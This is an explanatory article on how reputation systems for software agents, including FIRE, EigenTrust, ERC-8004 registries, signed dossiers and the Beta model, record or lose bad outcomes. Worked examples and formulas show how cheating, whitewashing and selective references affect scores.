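# Positive-only and two-sided reputation: how trust systems for agents record bad conduct and dishonesty

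## What does a reputation record contain?

A reputation system collects reports of how its participants behaved in the past, combines them, and gives the result to whoever is choosing a partner. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2000) defined the term in much this way when the familiar case was eBay, where people sent money to sellers they would never meet. Software agents now face the same choice. An agent is a program, or a person or firm acting through one, that chooses partners and acts on its own account. Before buying data from another agent or giving it part of a job, an agent may want to check that agent's reputation record, the stored history of past interactions used to compute a score.

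*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed public registries for AI agents, kept on blockchains (shared ledgers that no single company runs), so that agents could pick partners "without pre-existing trust". The registries went live in January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted about 155,000 feedback records in them by mid-May.

Reputation systems differ in how they handle bad outcomes. In a positive-only record, only good outcomes can change the score. A two-sided record stores good and bad outcomes separately and uses both.

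### Two sources of evidence

*Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) explains why strangers are a problem in open systems, where agents belong to different owners and come and go freely. An agent can sell shoddy goods, leave as soon as the buyer has paid, and rejoin under another name. Marketplace rules block some of these tricks. To guard against the others, the buyer has to judge each partner from evidence of past conduct.

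That evidence comes from the buyer's own dealings or from witnesses, which are agents that report their experience of another agent to third parties. *Certified Reputation* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) describes drawbacks of both. An agent that relies on its own experience chooses badly until it has dealt with a partner often enough, and witnesses are self-interested and may be unwilling to share what they know.

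Witnesses may also lie. In *Managing Trust in a Peer-2-Peer Information System*, Aberer and Despotovic (2001) consider an agent $q$ that wants to judge $p$. It has its own observations $t(q,p)$ and the observations $t(r,p)$ of whichever witnesses $r$ it can reach. Each $t(r,p)$ is only as reliable as $r$. To check $r$, $q$ would need witnesses about $r$, then witnesses about those witnesses, and would soon be exploring the whole network.

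### From outcome to decision

*An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) presents the FIRE model. It gives the example of an agent $a$ that subscribes to a news service that agent $b$ runs.

When a news item arrives, $a$ observes whether it is on topic and accurate, then reports the outcome as a rating $(a, b, c, i, v)$. The rating consists of the rater $a$, the rated agent $b$, the aspect being judged $c$ (such as quality or honesty), the interaction $i$, and a value $v$ between −1 and +1. This value reflects the rater's opinion of the outcome, so a late but accurate story might earn +0.5 from one subscriber and −0.5 from another.

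Next, $a$ stores the rating in its own database, which keeps only a fixed number of the latest ratings for each partner, and shares it with agents that ask. To combine the ratings into a score, $a$ takes a weighted mean in which old ratings fade:

$$T = \frac{\sum_i \omega_i v_i}{\sum_i \omega_i}, \qquad \omega_i = e^{-\Delta t_i/\lambda}$$

Here $\Delta t_i$ is the age of a rating and $\lambda$ sets how fast ratings fade. With $\lambda$ at about 7.2 days, a rating from five days ago counts half as much as one from today. If $a$ rated $b$ −0.6 five days ago and +0.8 today, the score is $(0.8 - 0.3)/1.5$, or about 0.33. Without the bad rating, it would be 0.8.

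Finally, $a$ uses the scores to choose a provider. In the simulations of FIRE, a consumer chooses either the provider with the highest score or one that it has no ratings for, and it tries unrated providers less often as it learns more.

eBay kept all ratings centrally, while an ERC-8004 registry keeps them on the ledger. Each ERC-8004 record holds a number that can be negative, its decimal places, two free-text tags that name what was measured, and a flag showing whether the client has withdrawn the feedback. Proof that the client paid can go only in a separate file, where it is optional. Xiong and colleagues found that feedback records are rarely based on an interaction that anyone can verify.

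The reports that enter a record may be untrue. False praise, also called ballot stuffing, is an untrue good report, and false accusation, or bad-mouthing, is an untrue bad one. Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. Sybil identities are many identities that one party runs to multiply its reports.

### Good events, bad events or both

The designer of a reputation system has to decide which events count as input to the score. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, sort systems by whether they take in good events, bad events or both. They argue that this choice determines which attacks matter. For example, a system that doesn't accept bad reports is immune to false accusation.

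A record of only good events can be as simple as a set of endorsements, which are certificates in which the issuer vouches for a service it prefers. Huynh and colleagues saw little value in endorsements because they don't show how well the service performs, and a provider that pleased the issuer may treat the next customer worse. eBay recorded both good and bad events. After a deal, each side could rate the other +1, 0 or −1, and the score was the sum of those ratings over six months.

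Aberer and Despotovic built a system that stores only complaints. They assumed that most agents behave honestly, so recording a deal that went well would add little information. When one agent cheats another, the victim files a complaint, and the cheat files one against the victim to hide what happened. An outsider who sees only these two complaints cannot tell who was at fault.

Repetition gives the cheat away. An agent that cheats two partners has two complaints against it and has filed two of its own, while each partner has filed one and received one. The score is therefore a product:

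$$T(p) = (\text{complaints filed by } p) \times (\text{complaints against } p)$$

The cheat scores 4 and each victim scores 1. To judge $p$, an agent compares the product with the average it has seen so far, and distrusts $p$ if the product is too far above that average. The formula relies on the cheat filing complaints against its victims. An agent that cheated everyone and never filed a complaint would score zero, the same as an honest agent that no one had complained about.

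The agents themselves store the complaints, with several copies spread over the network, and an agent can end up storing complaints about itself. Aberer and Despotovic accept this because it should be rare in a large population and the other copies can be used to check its copy.

In one simulation of 128 agents, up to a quarter were cheats, and four honest agents judged a random sample of the others. With 32 cheats that each cheated in one deal out of four, and the best settings, the assessors judged cheats 140 times. They identified the cheat in 137 cases and reached no decision in the other three. They did worse when the cheating rate varied, with the first cheat cheating in every deal, the second in half its deals, the third in a third, and so on. Many of these agents cheated very rarely, and the assessors wrongly trusted the cheat in 30 of 88 judgements.

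A complaint-only record also does not record good conduct. Hoffman and colleagues observe that a newcomer gets the same score as an agent that has behaved well for years. This makes whitewashing very attractive, because a cheat can regain the best possible score by changing its name.

### Four ways to end up with a positive-only record

A record can become positive-only unintentionally, because bad outcomes can be lost at several points between the interaction and the score.

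Some systems do not collect negative reports from witnesses. CORE, a 2002 system for mobile networks in which devices forward each other's traffic, lets a device rate its own dealings with a neighbour from −1 to +1, but witnesses may pass on only good observations, to keep out false accusations. Each device therefore has a two-sided view of the neighbours it has dealt with and a positive-only view of everyone else.

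eBay let people report bad outcomes, but few did. In *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, Resnick and Zeckhauser examined a large set of eBay data from 1999. They found feedback on more than half of the transactions, though a large minority had none, and nearly all of the feedback was positive. Catherine Dupree, describing Zeckhauser's findings in *Harvard Magazine*, put the negative share of buyers' feedback at 1 percent. Honest trading may explain some of this, but Resnick and Zeckhauser thought the feedback was much more positive than one could reasonably expect. The profiles still predicted later performance to some degree.

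In the ERC-8004 registries on one blockchain, Xiong and colleagues found 957 records with the tag "miner-vouch", all with the value 1. Every miner may have deserved the vouch, or clients with a low opinion of a miner may not file one.

A system can also receive reports of bad outcomes and then lose that information when it calculates scores. EigenTrust, a 2003 algorithm for file-sharing networks, uses clipping, which means replacing negative scores with zero before combining scores. SPORAS, an early centralised model, keeps more of the information. A bad rating lowers a high score, but no score can fall below a new user's, so further cheating by an agent already at that minimum doesn't change its score. The minimum is meant to remove any benefit from whitewashing, which is rejoining under a new identity to escape a bad record, but it also means that honest newcomers start with the same score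 as known cheats.

The agent being rated may also influence what others see. In FIRE, an agent can collect signed ratings from past partners and show them to new ones, like references for a job. Huynh and colleagues expect a rational agent to show only its best ratings, and warn that such references probably overestimate the agent. They kept the feature because it works quickly. In a simulated society of 100 providers and 500 consumers, consumers with access to references did better after five interactions than consumers relying on their own experience did after more than a hundred. However, all agents in that simulation reported honestly, an assumption that favors references.

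Early drafts of ERC-8004 also gave the rated agent some control over who could rate it. In the version by De Rossi and colleagues, an agent that accepted a task authorised the client to leave feedback. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, required a signed permission with an expiry date, and the registry rejected feedback without one. The agent signed before doing the work, so it could not wait to see its ratings and keep only the best, but it could refuse to sign for a client that seemed likely to complain, or set the permission to expire early. The current version drops the requirement and lets anyone except the agent's owner and operators rate it.

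Whether lost information can be recovered depends on where it was lost. Someone who has kept the ratings can undo clipping by applying a different formula to them. This isn't possible in SPORAS, which updates a running score and does not store all the ratings. No formula can recover an outcome that nobody reported or that the agent kept to itself.

### A bad record, no record and a mixed record

A buyer would want to treat an agent with ten bad outcomes differently from one that has never dealt with anyone, and both differently from one with five good outcomes and five bad. The choice of score determines whether the buyer can tell them apart, as the table shows for equally weighted ratings of +1 and −1.

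| Score | Ten bad | No dealings | Five good, five bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of good outcomes | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Number of complaints received | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| eBay's sum | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| FIRE's weighted mean | −1 | no value | 0 |
| Good and bad counted separately | 0 and 10 | 0 and 0 | 5 and 5 |

A count of good outcomes gives a proven cheat and a newcomer the same score, so it does not distinguish distrust from ignorance. Distrust is a judgement, based on evidence, that an agent will behave badly, and nobody has any evidence about the newcomer. eBay's sum of positive and negative ratings separates these two agents, but it gives the newcomer the same zero as an agent that cheats half the time.

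FIRE avoids both mistakes by giving an unrated agent no score and putting it on a separate list. Its rating scale was less clear at first, because a rating of 0 in an earlier version of the model (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2004, *FIRE*) meant "neutral or uncertain". The 2006 version narrowed this to neutral.

An average is not enough to describe a mixed record, because ten ratings of 0 have the same mean as five of +1 and five of −1. The second set contains conflict, which is disagreement within the evidence about one agent. Conflict can come from mixed outcomes, as here, or from witnesses who contradict each other. FIRE detects it with a deviation measure, which is 1 minus half the average distance of the ratings from their mean. The agent with ten 0s scores 1, and the agent with mixed ratings scores 0.5.

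Conflict is also different from a lack of certainty. Certainty is how firmly the evidence supports an estimate of an agent's conduct, whatever that estimate is. One good deal and one bad deal are weak evidence of how often an agent fails, but fifty of each leave little doubt that it fails about half the time. FIRE's deviation measure is 0.5 in both cases, so the model needs a second measure to distinguish them, one that increases with the number and freshness of the ratings.

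## What goes wrong when only good outcomes count?

A positive-only record has other faults besides confusing newcomers with proven cheats. Four agents that sell the same service can illustrate them. P has done 40 jobs, all with good outcomes. Q also has 40 good outcomes but has cheated another 20 clients. R is new, and S has cheated all 30 of its clients.

| Agent | Good | Bad | Count of good | Good minus bad | Share good |
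|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| Q | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no value |
| S | 0 | 30 | 0 | −30 | 0% |

If only good outcomes count, buyers can't tell P from Q or R from S. They have no reason to prefer P to Q, even though Q has cheated one client in three.

### Volume and the meaning of zero

A count of good outcomes rises with the number of jobs as well as with their quality. An agent that takes 400 jobs and cheats on half of them has 200 good outcomes, while an agent that does 100 jobs honestly has 100. A buyer who chooses the agent with the higher count would hire the one that cheats. An agent that cheats on a fraction $q$ of its jobs needs $1/(1-q)$ times as many jobs to match an honest agent's count, which is twice as many if it cheats half the time and ten times as many if it cheats nine times in ten. A program that can serve many clients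 at once may find it easy to take on that many jobs.

Subtracting bad outcomes reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the large agent defrauds only a quarter of its 400 clients, it scores 300 − 100 = 200 and still beats the honest agent's 100. Huynh and colleagues similarly object that, under eBay's summed score, a user who has built up a high total can cheat a few times and keep a positive reputation.

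Another problem is that R and S both have a score of zero. If buyers avoid every agent with a zero, R never gets a first job. If they try such agents, they will hire S as readily as R.

FIRE keeps a separate list of providers that a consumer hasn't rated, and this list depends on recording bad outcomes as well as good ones. A provider that turns out badly gets a low rating and leaves the list, so the same consumer won't try it as an unknown again. If only good outcomes were recorded, a provider that cheated every client would never leave the list.

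### When does cheating pay?

In a positive-only record cheating never lowers the score. The agent only misses the good report that it would have earned by doing the job honestly. Let $g$ be the extra profit from cheating on one job, and let $V(n)$ be the value of the future business that an agent can expect with $n$ good reports. If every satisfied client files a report, an honest job takes the agent to $n+1$ and a dishonest one leaves it at $n$. As far as reputation is concerned, cheating pays when

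$$g > V(n+1) - V(n)$$

The right-hand side is the value of one more good report. (The cheat may also lose that client's future custom or face a refund claim, but those losses don't depend on the score.) For P, it is the value of a 41st good report, which is probably small because few buyers would care about the difference between 40 and 41. So the agents with the longest records may have the least to lose from cheating. They lose even less if some satisfied clients never report. If only half of satisfied clients report, an honest job earns half a report on average, so the expected loss from cheating is half as large.

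Now suppose that buyers look at the share of good outcomes instead. An agent with $k$ good outcomes in $n$ jobs moves to $(k+1)/(n+1)$ if the next job is honest and to $k/(n+1)$ if it cheats. Writing $W$ for the value of future business at a given share, cheating pays when

$$g > W\left(\frac{k+1}{n+1}\right) - W\left(\frac{k}{n+1}\right)$$

P would stay at 100% by being honest and fall to 40/41, or 97.6%, by cheating, which is also a small penalty. The gap between the two shares is $1/(n+1)$, so a single fraud matters less as the record gets longer.

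The two scores differ more when the agent keeps cheating. If buyers hire anyone with at least 40 good outcomes, P can cheat every client from now on and still be hired. If they require a share of at least 95%, P can cheat twice and still qualify, with 40 good outcomes out of 42 (95.2%). A third fraud would lower its share to 93%, so P would first need 57 good outcomes. In the long run, it needs 19 honest jobs for every fraud. Unlike a count, a share therefore limits how often an agent can cheat and still be hired.

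The share also separates R, for which it has no value, from S, for which it is 0%. But it handles short records poorly, because an agent with one good job gets the same 100% as P. The Beta score corrects this by accounting for the amount of evidence.

### EigenTrust: subtract, clip and combine

Some systems collect bad outcomes and then discard part of that information. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003) proposed one such algorithm for file-sharing networks in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*. Malicious peers (computers on the network) were answering almost any search with a decoy file. Kamvar and colleagues wanted to identify these peers rather than the files, because one peer can produce an unlimited number of bad files.

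In EigenTrust, peer $i$ rates each download from peer $j$ as +1 or −1. A download might earn −1 because the file was fake or because the transfer broke off. The sum is $i$'s local trust in $j$:

$$s_{ij} = sat(i,j) - unsat(i,j)$$

Next, $i$ clips any negative value and divides by the total:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(s_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_k \max(s_{ik}, 0)}$$

Each peer now has one unit of trust to divide among the others. Without this normalisation, malicious peers could assign arbitrarily high values to each other and arbitrarily low values to good peers. Clipping keeps every share between 0 and 1, so the shares can be treated as probabilities.

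Suppose one peer, A, was the client in all the dealings in the example. Its local values for P, Q, R and S are 40, 20, 0 and −30. Clipping changes these to 40, 20, 0 and 0, and normalisation then gives 2/3, 1/3, 0 and 0. EigenTrust therefore separates P from Q, which a count of good outcomes could not do, but it doesn't separate R from S. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that a peer gives the same value to one it has never met as to one that has served it badly.

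This makes EigenTrust a clipped system rather than a purely positive-only one. Bad outcomes cancel good ones until the local value reaches zero, after which they have no effect. One more bad file would lower Q's local value with A by one point but leave S's unchanged.

As with the minimum score in SPORAS, an advantage of the floor at zero is that S would gain nothing by coming back under a new name.

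Normalisation also loses information, because two peers with equal shares might both be excellent or both be mediocre. If A had dealt only with Q, Q would receive all of A's trust despite its 20 bad files.

#### From local trust to a global score

A peer's own experience covers only a small part of the network, so it asks the peers that it trusts, and gives more weight to those it trusts more. Peer $i$'s trust in $k$ becomes

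$$t_{ik} = \sum_j c_{ij}\,c_{jk}$$

A peer can then ask its friends' friends, and so on. If $C$ is the matrix of all the shares, each further round multiplies the list of scores by $C^T$. Under mild conditions, the list settles on the same values whichever peer started the process. These values form the principal left eigenvector of $C$, which another round would not change. Kamvar and colleagues explain this more intuitively by imagining someone who wanders through the network, moving from peer $i$ to peer $j$ with probability $c_{ij}$. A peer's global score is the fraction of time the wanderer spends there in the long run.

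A group of malicious peers could trap the wanderer by trusting only each other. To prevent this, EigenTrust relies on a few pre-trusted peers, for example the designers of the network. Let $p$ be a list that divides one unit of trust equally among them and gives everyone else zero. The calculation starts from $p$ and repeats

$$t^{(k+1)} = (1-a)\,C^T t^{(k)} + a\,p$$

until the scores stop changing. The constant $a$ is the chance that the wanderer jumps back to a pre-trusted peer at each step. Any peer without a positive opinion of anyone also uses $p$ as its own list of shares. Kamvar and colleagues stress that the method cannot do without pre-trusted peers, and that none of them may belong to a malicious group.

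Suppose A is the only pre-trusted peer, with the shares worked out above. P gives good ratings only to A. Q and S are accomplices who give good ratings only to each other. R has rated nobody, so its trust goes to A by default. With $a = 0.5$, A has 0.5 after the first round, P has 0.33 and Q has 0.17. In the second round, S also gains trust because Q passes its trust to S. The final scores for two values of $a$ are as follows.

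| | A | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 0.2$ | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.21 |
| $a = 0.5$ | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.07 |

Without any jumps, the wanderer would eventually go from A to Q and then move between Q and S forever. Jumping back half the time puts P ahead of the accomplices, but jumping back one time in five doesn't. In both cases S finishes above R, even though A's only experience of S is 30 bad files. A can refuse to give S any trust, but it can't reduce the trust S gets from Q.

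Clipping can hide bad conduct even when nobody lies. In the example, A received both good and bad files from Q, so it could subtract the bad from the good. Suppose instead that Q gave 40 good files to one peer and 20 bad files to another. The victim's local value of −20 is clipped to zero, so deleting those 20 downloads from its history would not change any score in the network. Against an agent that treats its regular clients well and cheats strangers, EigenTrust is no better than a positive-only record. This could matter a good deal in practice, since Kamvar and colleagues expect most peers to deal with only a few others.

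EigenTrust has protections against other kinds of manipulation. Several other peers, called score managers, separately compute each peer's score, and a majority vote settles any disagreement. The scores also settle quickly, taking fewer than ten rounds in a simulated network of 1,000 peers. Kamvar and colleagues accepted the drawbacks of clipping partly because it lets the network skip a computationally heavy renormalisation in each round, and their simulations still showed far fewer fake downloads.

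### References that an agent chooses for itself

EigenTrust loses bad outcomes in the calculation. FIRE's certified reputation system uses signed references, and the rated agent can withhold the bad ones. Huynh and colleagues designed this method for buyers who have never dealt with a provider and can't find witnesses.

A new buyer asks the provider for references on some aspect of the service, such as quality, and combines them using the same formula it applies to its own ratings. Each reference carries a signature that shows who wrote it and reveals any alteration. Only two agents are involved, so this takes much less work than searching for witnesses.

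If ratings are either good or bad, the result for the four agents is the same as before. P and Q each show 40 good references, and Q withholds its 20 bad ones. R has no references and S has only bad ones, so neither shows any.

Huynh and colleagues expected agents to select their references in this way, so they give references a weight of 0.5, the lowest of FIRE's four sources of evidence. Witnesses get 1, and the buyer's own experience and rules about an agent's role each get 2. The low weight helps when a buyer has other evidence to set against the references. But certified reputation was meant for buyers who have only references, and in that case the weight cancels out of FIRE's weighted average, leaving the inflated score unchanged. FIRE does attach a low reliability value to the score, which a careful buyer could take as a warning.

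The method still performed very well in simulation. Each interaction gave the consumer a gain between −10 and +10. One group of consumers used their own experience and witnesses, and a second group also used references.

| Average gain | 1st interaction | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience and witnesses | −0.50 | 0.40 | 2.57 |
| Experience, witnesses and references | 0.71 | 5.02 | 5.89 |

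When the buyer used only one source besides its own experience, the simulation also finished about 15 times faster with references than with witnesses.

References that flatter the provider can be this useful partly because the simulated referees were honest and partly because nearly all the simulated providers were consistent. A typical bad provider had an average performance of about −5, with a standard deviation of 2. If it showed only the best of its last ten ratings, that rating would be about −1.9 on average. For a typical good provider, with an average of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 1, it would be about 9. Both look better than they are, but the buyer still ranks them correctly.

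Selection does more damage when an agent's conduct varies. The simulation included "intermittent" providers, whose performance fell at random between −5 and +5. If their performance was spread evenly over that range, it averaged 0, but the best of ten ratings would be about 4.1, making an intermittent provider look like one of the better ordinary ones. Q, which does good work for some clients and cheats others, is most like these providers, but they made up only 5 of the 100 in the simulation. The result is therefore good evidence that references help buyers find competent providers, but little evidence of whether they expose an occasional cheat.

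Referees may also hesitate to write a bad reference. The provider sees every rating, so it could retaliate against a critic, or treat that client better next time to get a better reference. Huynh and colleagues mention both possibilities and leave them for later work. *Trust and Reputation in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Huynh, 2006) extends FIRE with a measure of each witness's and referee's credibility to deal with inaccurate reports. Selection is a different problem, because every reference a provider chooses to show could be accurate.

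### Can a dossier stop an agent from dropping bad reports?

A group at the Pontifical Catholic University of Paraná in Brazil tried to keep the convenience of references without letting the agent choose among them. Vanderson Botelho da Silva took part throughout and appears as Silva in two theses and as Botêlho in a conference paper.

*Um modelo de confiança certificado baseado em assinatura digital* (Silva, 2009) presented the first version, which was close to certified reputation. A client gave the provider an encrypted rating, which the provider stored and used as testimony. In a simulated stock market where providers recommended buying or selling a share, Silva found that this helped clients choose better partners. The encryption protects the ratings that a provider shows, but doesn't help clients detect missing ones.

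In 2015 Borges, Botêlho and colleagues, in *Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, added links between the ratings and called the collection a dossier. When a provider joins the system, an accredited inspector agent signs a neutral first entry. Each later rating links to the entry before it. To check a dossier, a buyer follows the links back from the latest rating, verifies each signature, and makes sure that the chain ends at an entry signed by an inspector. Inspectors also add checkpoint entries from time to time and publish the latest one, so that anyone can check whether the dossier still contains it.

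Borges and colleagues conclude that a provider can neither alter a rating nor leave one out. The claim about altering seems right, but the claim about leaving ratings out is true only of older ones. If Q removes a rating from the middle of the chain, the link in the next rating exposes the gap. But nothing links to the newest rating yet, so Q can discard a bad rating as soon as it arrives and show the next client a chain that stops just before it. That client's rating then links to the older entry, and the dossier passes every check. A checkpoint prevents this only if an inspector added it after the bad rating entered the chain. Since every rating is the newest one when it arrives, Q could discard all 20 bad ratings, one at a time, as long as it discarded each one before the next checkpoint.

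The rule for simultaneous ratings makes things worse because it would give a dishonest provider a good excuse for refusing a complaint. If two clients send ratings at the same moment, the provider accepts the first and refuses the second, and the second client has to resend theirs with a new link. Honest providers need this rule to keep the chain in order.

The experiments in the 2015 paper don't settle the question, because no agent in them tried to hide a bad rating. The agents planned how to drive freight trains, and the experiments measured how much the plans improved when the agents shared their experience.

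Silva (2017) points out in *Dossiê* that signatures still allow a malicious agent to remove unfavourable ratings selectively, and that a provider could even build a completely new dossier without those ratings. The revised model therefore stores a summary of each dossier on a distributed ledger, which the provider can't rewrite. The summary is the root of a Merkle tree, a single value computed from all the ratings, so it changes if any rating is altered or removed.

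Whenever the provider receives a rating, it has to record a new entry on the ledger. The entry contains the new summary, a fingerprint of the rating and a link to the provider's previous entry. Anyone can follow these entries back to see which ratings the dossier should contain. If the provider starts a fresh dossier, its old entries stay on the ledger under the same digital certificate.

The provider could still ignore a bad rating and record nothing. In Silva's 2017 model, the client waits for the provider to tell it which block of the ledger holds the entry. If the client hears nothing, it can expose the omission by putting a complaint on the ledger together with the missing rating.

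This protection also has a gap. Silva argues that others can verify a complaint because the agents in the deal have signed the rating. If the provider's signature is necessary, it can refuse to sign a bad rating unless it has to commit before knowing what the rating will be. If the client's signature is enough, someone who never dealt with the provider could post a false accusation. One solution would be a contract signed before the work starts.

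Silva compared the dossier with established trust models in six simulated set-ups that differed in whether agents were honest and how providers' performance changed over time. The dossier did at least as well as the other models. But like any system of references, it can only store the ratings that clients choose to write.

### When missing praise is evidence

A positive-only record can reveal bad conduct if buyers also know how many jobs the agent has done. Suppose every satisfied client leaves a good report and no cheated client does. Agent P has 40 good reports from 40 jobs, Q has 40 from 60, R has none from none, and S has none from 30. Subtracting good reports from jobs shows that P and R cheated nobody, Q cheated 20 clients, and S cheated 30.

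In reality some satisfied clients say nothing. Let $r$ be the probability that a satisfied client leaves praise, $n$ the number of jobs and $m$ the number of good reports. If cheated clients never leave praise, an estimate of the share of good outcomes is

$$\frac{m}{r\,n}$$

If a satisfied client leaves praise with probability $r$, they stay silent with probability $1-r$. A cheated client always stays silent, so each silence multiplies the odds that the job went badly by $1/(1-r)$. The odds rise tenfold if 90% of satisfied clients leave praise, double if half do, and rise by only about 11% if 10% do.

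Many silences together can still be strong evidence. At a reporting rate of one half, an honest agent would go through 30 jobs without any praise about one time in a billion, so a buyer could be confident that S is not just unlucky. At a rate of 5%, the same thing would happen to about one honest agent in five. Q is harder to detect. At a rate of one half, it would get about 20 good reports from its 60 jobs, while an honest agent would average 30. An honest agent would get 20 or fewer less than 1% of the time, so Q would look suspicious, but a buyer would need a fairly long record to notice.

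Buyers have to get the number of jobs from someone other than the agent. A marketplace that handles the payments has this number, and a public ledger might too. An ERC-8004 registry doesn't provide it by itself, because nobody has to register a job that received no feedback.

The reporting rate is harder to find out. When buyers know neither the rate nor the agent's honesty, few good reports could mean bad work or clients who seldom report. Buyers can still compare agents whose clients report at the same rate, because Q gets two-thirds as much praise per job as P whatever that rate is. The comparison fails if one agent's clients are programs that always report and another's are people who rarely do. An agent can also raise its rate by reminding happy clients to report, or make up for missing reports with false praise.

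One remedy is to make references compulsory, and Huynh and colleagues suggest that giving one could be a standard part of any contract for a task. They mention this as a way to make clients cooperate, but it would also bring the reporting rate close to 100%. A buyer who knew the number of contracts could then count every missing reference as a bad one, so Q would gain nothing by hiding its 20.

Dividing praise by the number of jobs also changes the incentive to cheat. Each dishonest job adds to the job count $n$ but not to the praise count $m$, so it lowers the score just as it would if the client had complained. The agent can avoid this only by keeping the job out of the count, for instance by persuading the client to pay outside the marketplace.

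## How are good and bad outcomes kept in one record?

The simplest two-sided record keeps two numbers for each agent, its good outcomes $r$ and its bad outcomes $s$. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, turn them into the score

$$\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

which estimates the probability that the agent's next job will turn out well. The four agents from the previous section get these scores:

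| Agent | Good | Bad | Beta score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Q | 40 | 20 | 0.66 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| S | 0 | 30 | 0.03 |

The score distinguishes P from Q and R from S, which a count of good outcomes could not do. It also adjusts for short records, so an agent whose only job went well scores 0.67, rather than the 1 it would get from the share of good outcomes.

The formula comes from a simple model in which each agent has an unknown probability $p$ of doing a job well. At first, every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Each good outcome multiplies the plausibility of a value by $p$, and each bad outcome multiplies it by $1-p$, so after $r$ good and $s$ bad outcomes it is proportional to $p^r(1-p)^s$. The score is the mean of this curve, which is a beta distribution. It equals the share of good outcomes in the agent's record after adding one imaginary good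 outcome and one imaginary bad one.

The system combines reports from several witnesses by adding up their counts, in any order. EigenTrust lost the record of Q's 20 bad files when they all went to one peer, but in this system they lower Q's score whoever received them. However, each job should count only once, so two witnesses who repeat the same rumour would distort the total.

A job can also count as partly good and partly bad. If a client rates it $v$, between −1 and +1, and the job has weight $w$, the system adds $w(1+v)/2$ to the good count and $w(1-v)/2$ to the bad count. A late but accurate news story rated +0.5, with a weight of 1, adds 0.75 to the good count and 0.25 to the bad. *MiniRep* (2026) compares ways to score AI agents that debate an answer. One of them is a version of this method that splits each contribution between the two counts according to its quality.

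The weight can depend on the price of the job. Jøsang and Ismail mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by rating each other and making honest sales. Weighting by price makes it harder to build such a record from cheap sales. If Q's 40 good jobs cost $1 each and its 20 frauds cost $10 each, weighting by price lowers its score from 0.66 to 0.17. But one accident on an expensive job can then outweigh a long run of good work on cheap ones.

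### Equal scores, unequal evidence

A newcomer and an agent with 50 good and 50 bad outcomes both have a Beta score of 0.5. The newcomer could be excellent or terrible, since its $p$ has a 95% chance of lying between 0.025 and 0.975. For the other agent, the same range is about 0.40 to 0.60. A buyer who tries the newcomer on a small job might discover a good supplier, but would learn very little from another job with the experienced agent.

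A cautious system can use the low end of the range as the score. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) does this for high-stakes decisions, using the Wilson bound, a standard formula for the lower limit of a 95% interval. The score is 0.91 for P, 0.40 for the agent with 50 good and 50 bad outcomes, and 0.21 for an agent whose only job went well. This protects buyers from trusting a short, good record too much, but it also makes it hard for a good newcomer to win important work.

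Subjective logic shows the amount of evidence separately. Jøsang, in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, divides an opinion about an agent into belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, which add up to 1. Jøsang, Cho and Chen (2018), in *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions*, give the formulas

$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+W},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+W},\qquad u=\frac{W}{r+s+W}$$

where $W$ is the weight of the starting assumption, normally 2.

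| Agent | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Q | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| R (newcomer) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| S | 0 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 50 good, 50 bad | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |

Distrust now appears as high disbelief, and ignorance as high uncertainty. To get back to a single probability, the buyer adds part of the uncertainty to the belief:

$$\text{probability of a good outcome} = b + a\,u$$

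The base rate $a$ is the probability the buyer would assign to an agent without a record. With $a = 0.5$, the formula gives the Beta score. In an example from Jøsang's *Subjective Logic* (2016), a belief of 0.4, an uncertainty of 0.4 and a base rate of 0.9 give a probability of 0.76.

The base rate affects how much a cheat can gain from whitewashing. With a base rate of 0.5, S could raise its score from 0.03 to 0.5 by returning under a new name. With a base rate of 0.1, it would get only 0.1, while P's score would hardly change. But honest newcomers would also start at 0.1, and some of them would never get a first job.

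### Ratings from Dempster–Shafer theory

Subjective logic takes its separation of belief, disbelief and uncertainty from Dempster–Shafer theory, in which evidence can support a set of possibilities without favouring any one of them. Yu and Singh (2002) applied the theory directly to agents in *An Evidential Model of Distributed Reputation Management*. They wanted to distinguish a bad reputation from no reputation, and argued that Bayesian methods can't separate disbelief from a lack of belief. The criticism is fair for a single probability, but the two counts behind a Beta score preserve the difference.

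In one method, a client rates the quality of each service from 0 to 1 and sets two thresholds, for example 0.4 and 0.7. Ratings of 0.7 or more count as evidence that the provider is trustworthy, ratings of 0.4 or less count as evidence that it is not, and those in between count as neither. If six of the last ten ratings are high, one is low and three are in between, the client has a belief of 0.6, a disbelief of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.3. The client trusts the provider if belief exceeds disbelief by a chosen margin. For a newcomer, belief and disbelief are both 0 and uncertainty is 1.

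For a provider with a record, this uncertainty measures how often the service was mediocre, regardless of the number of ratings. One excellent job therefore produces a belief of 1, the same as ten excellent jobs. Yu and Singh acknowledge in their longer account of the method, *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce*, that the first transaction matters a lot. A cheat could exploit this by doing a single job well.

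### Measuring certainty

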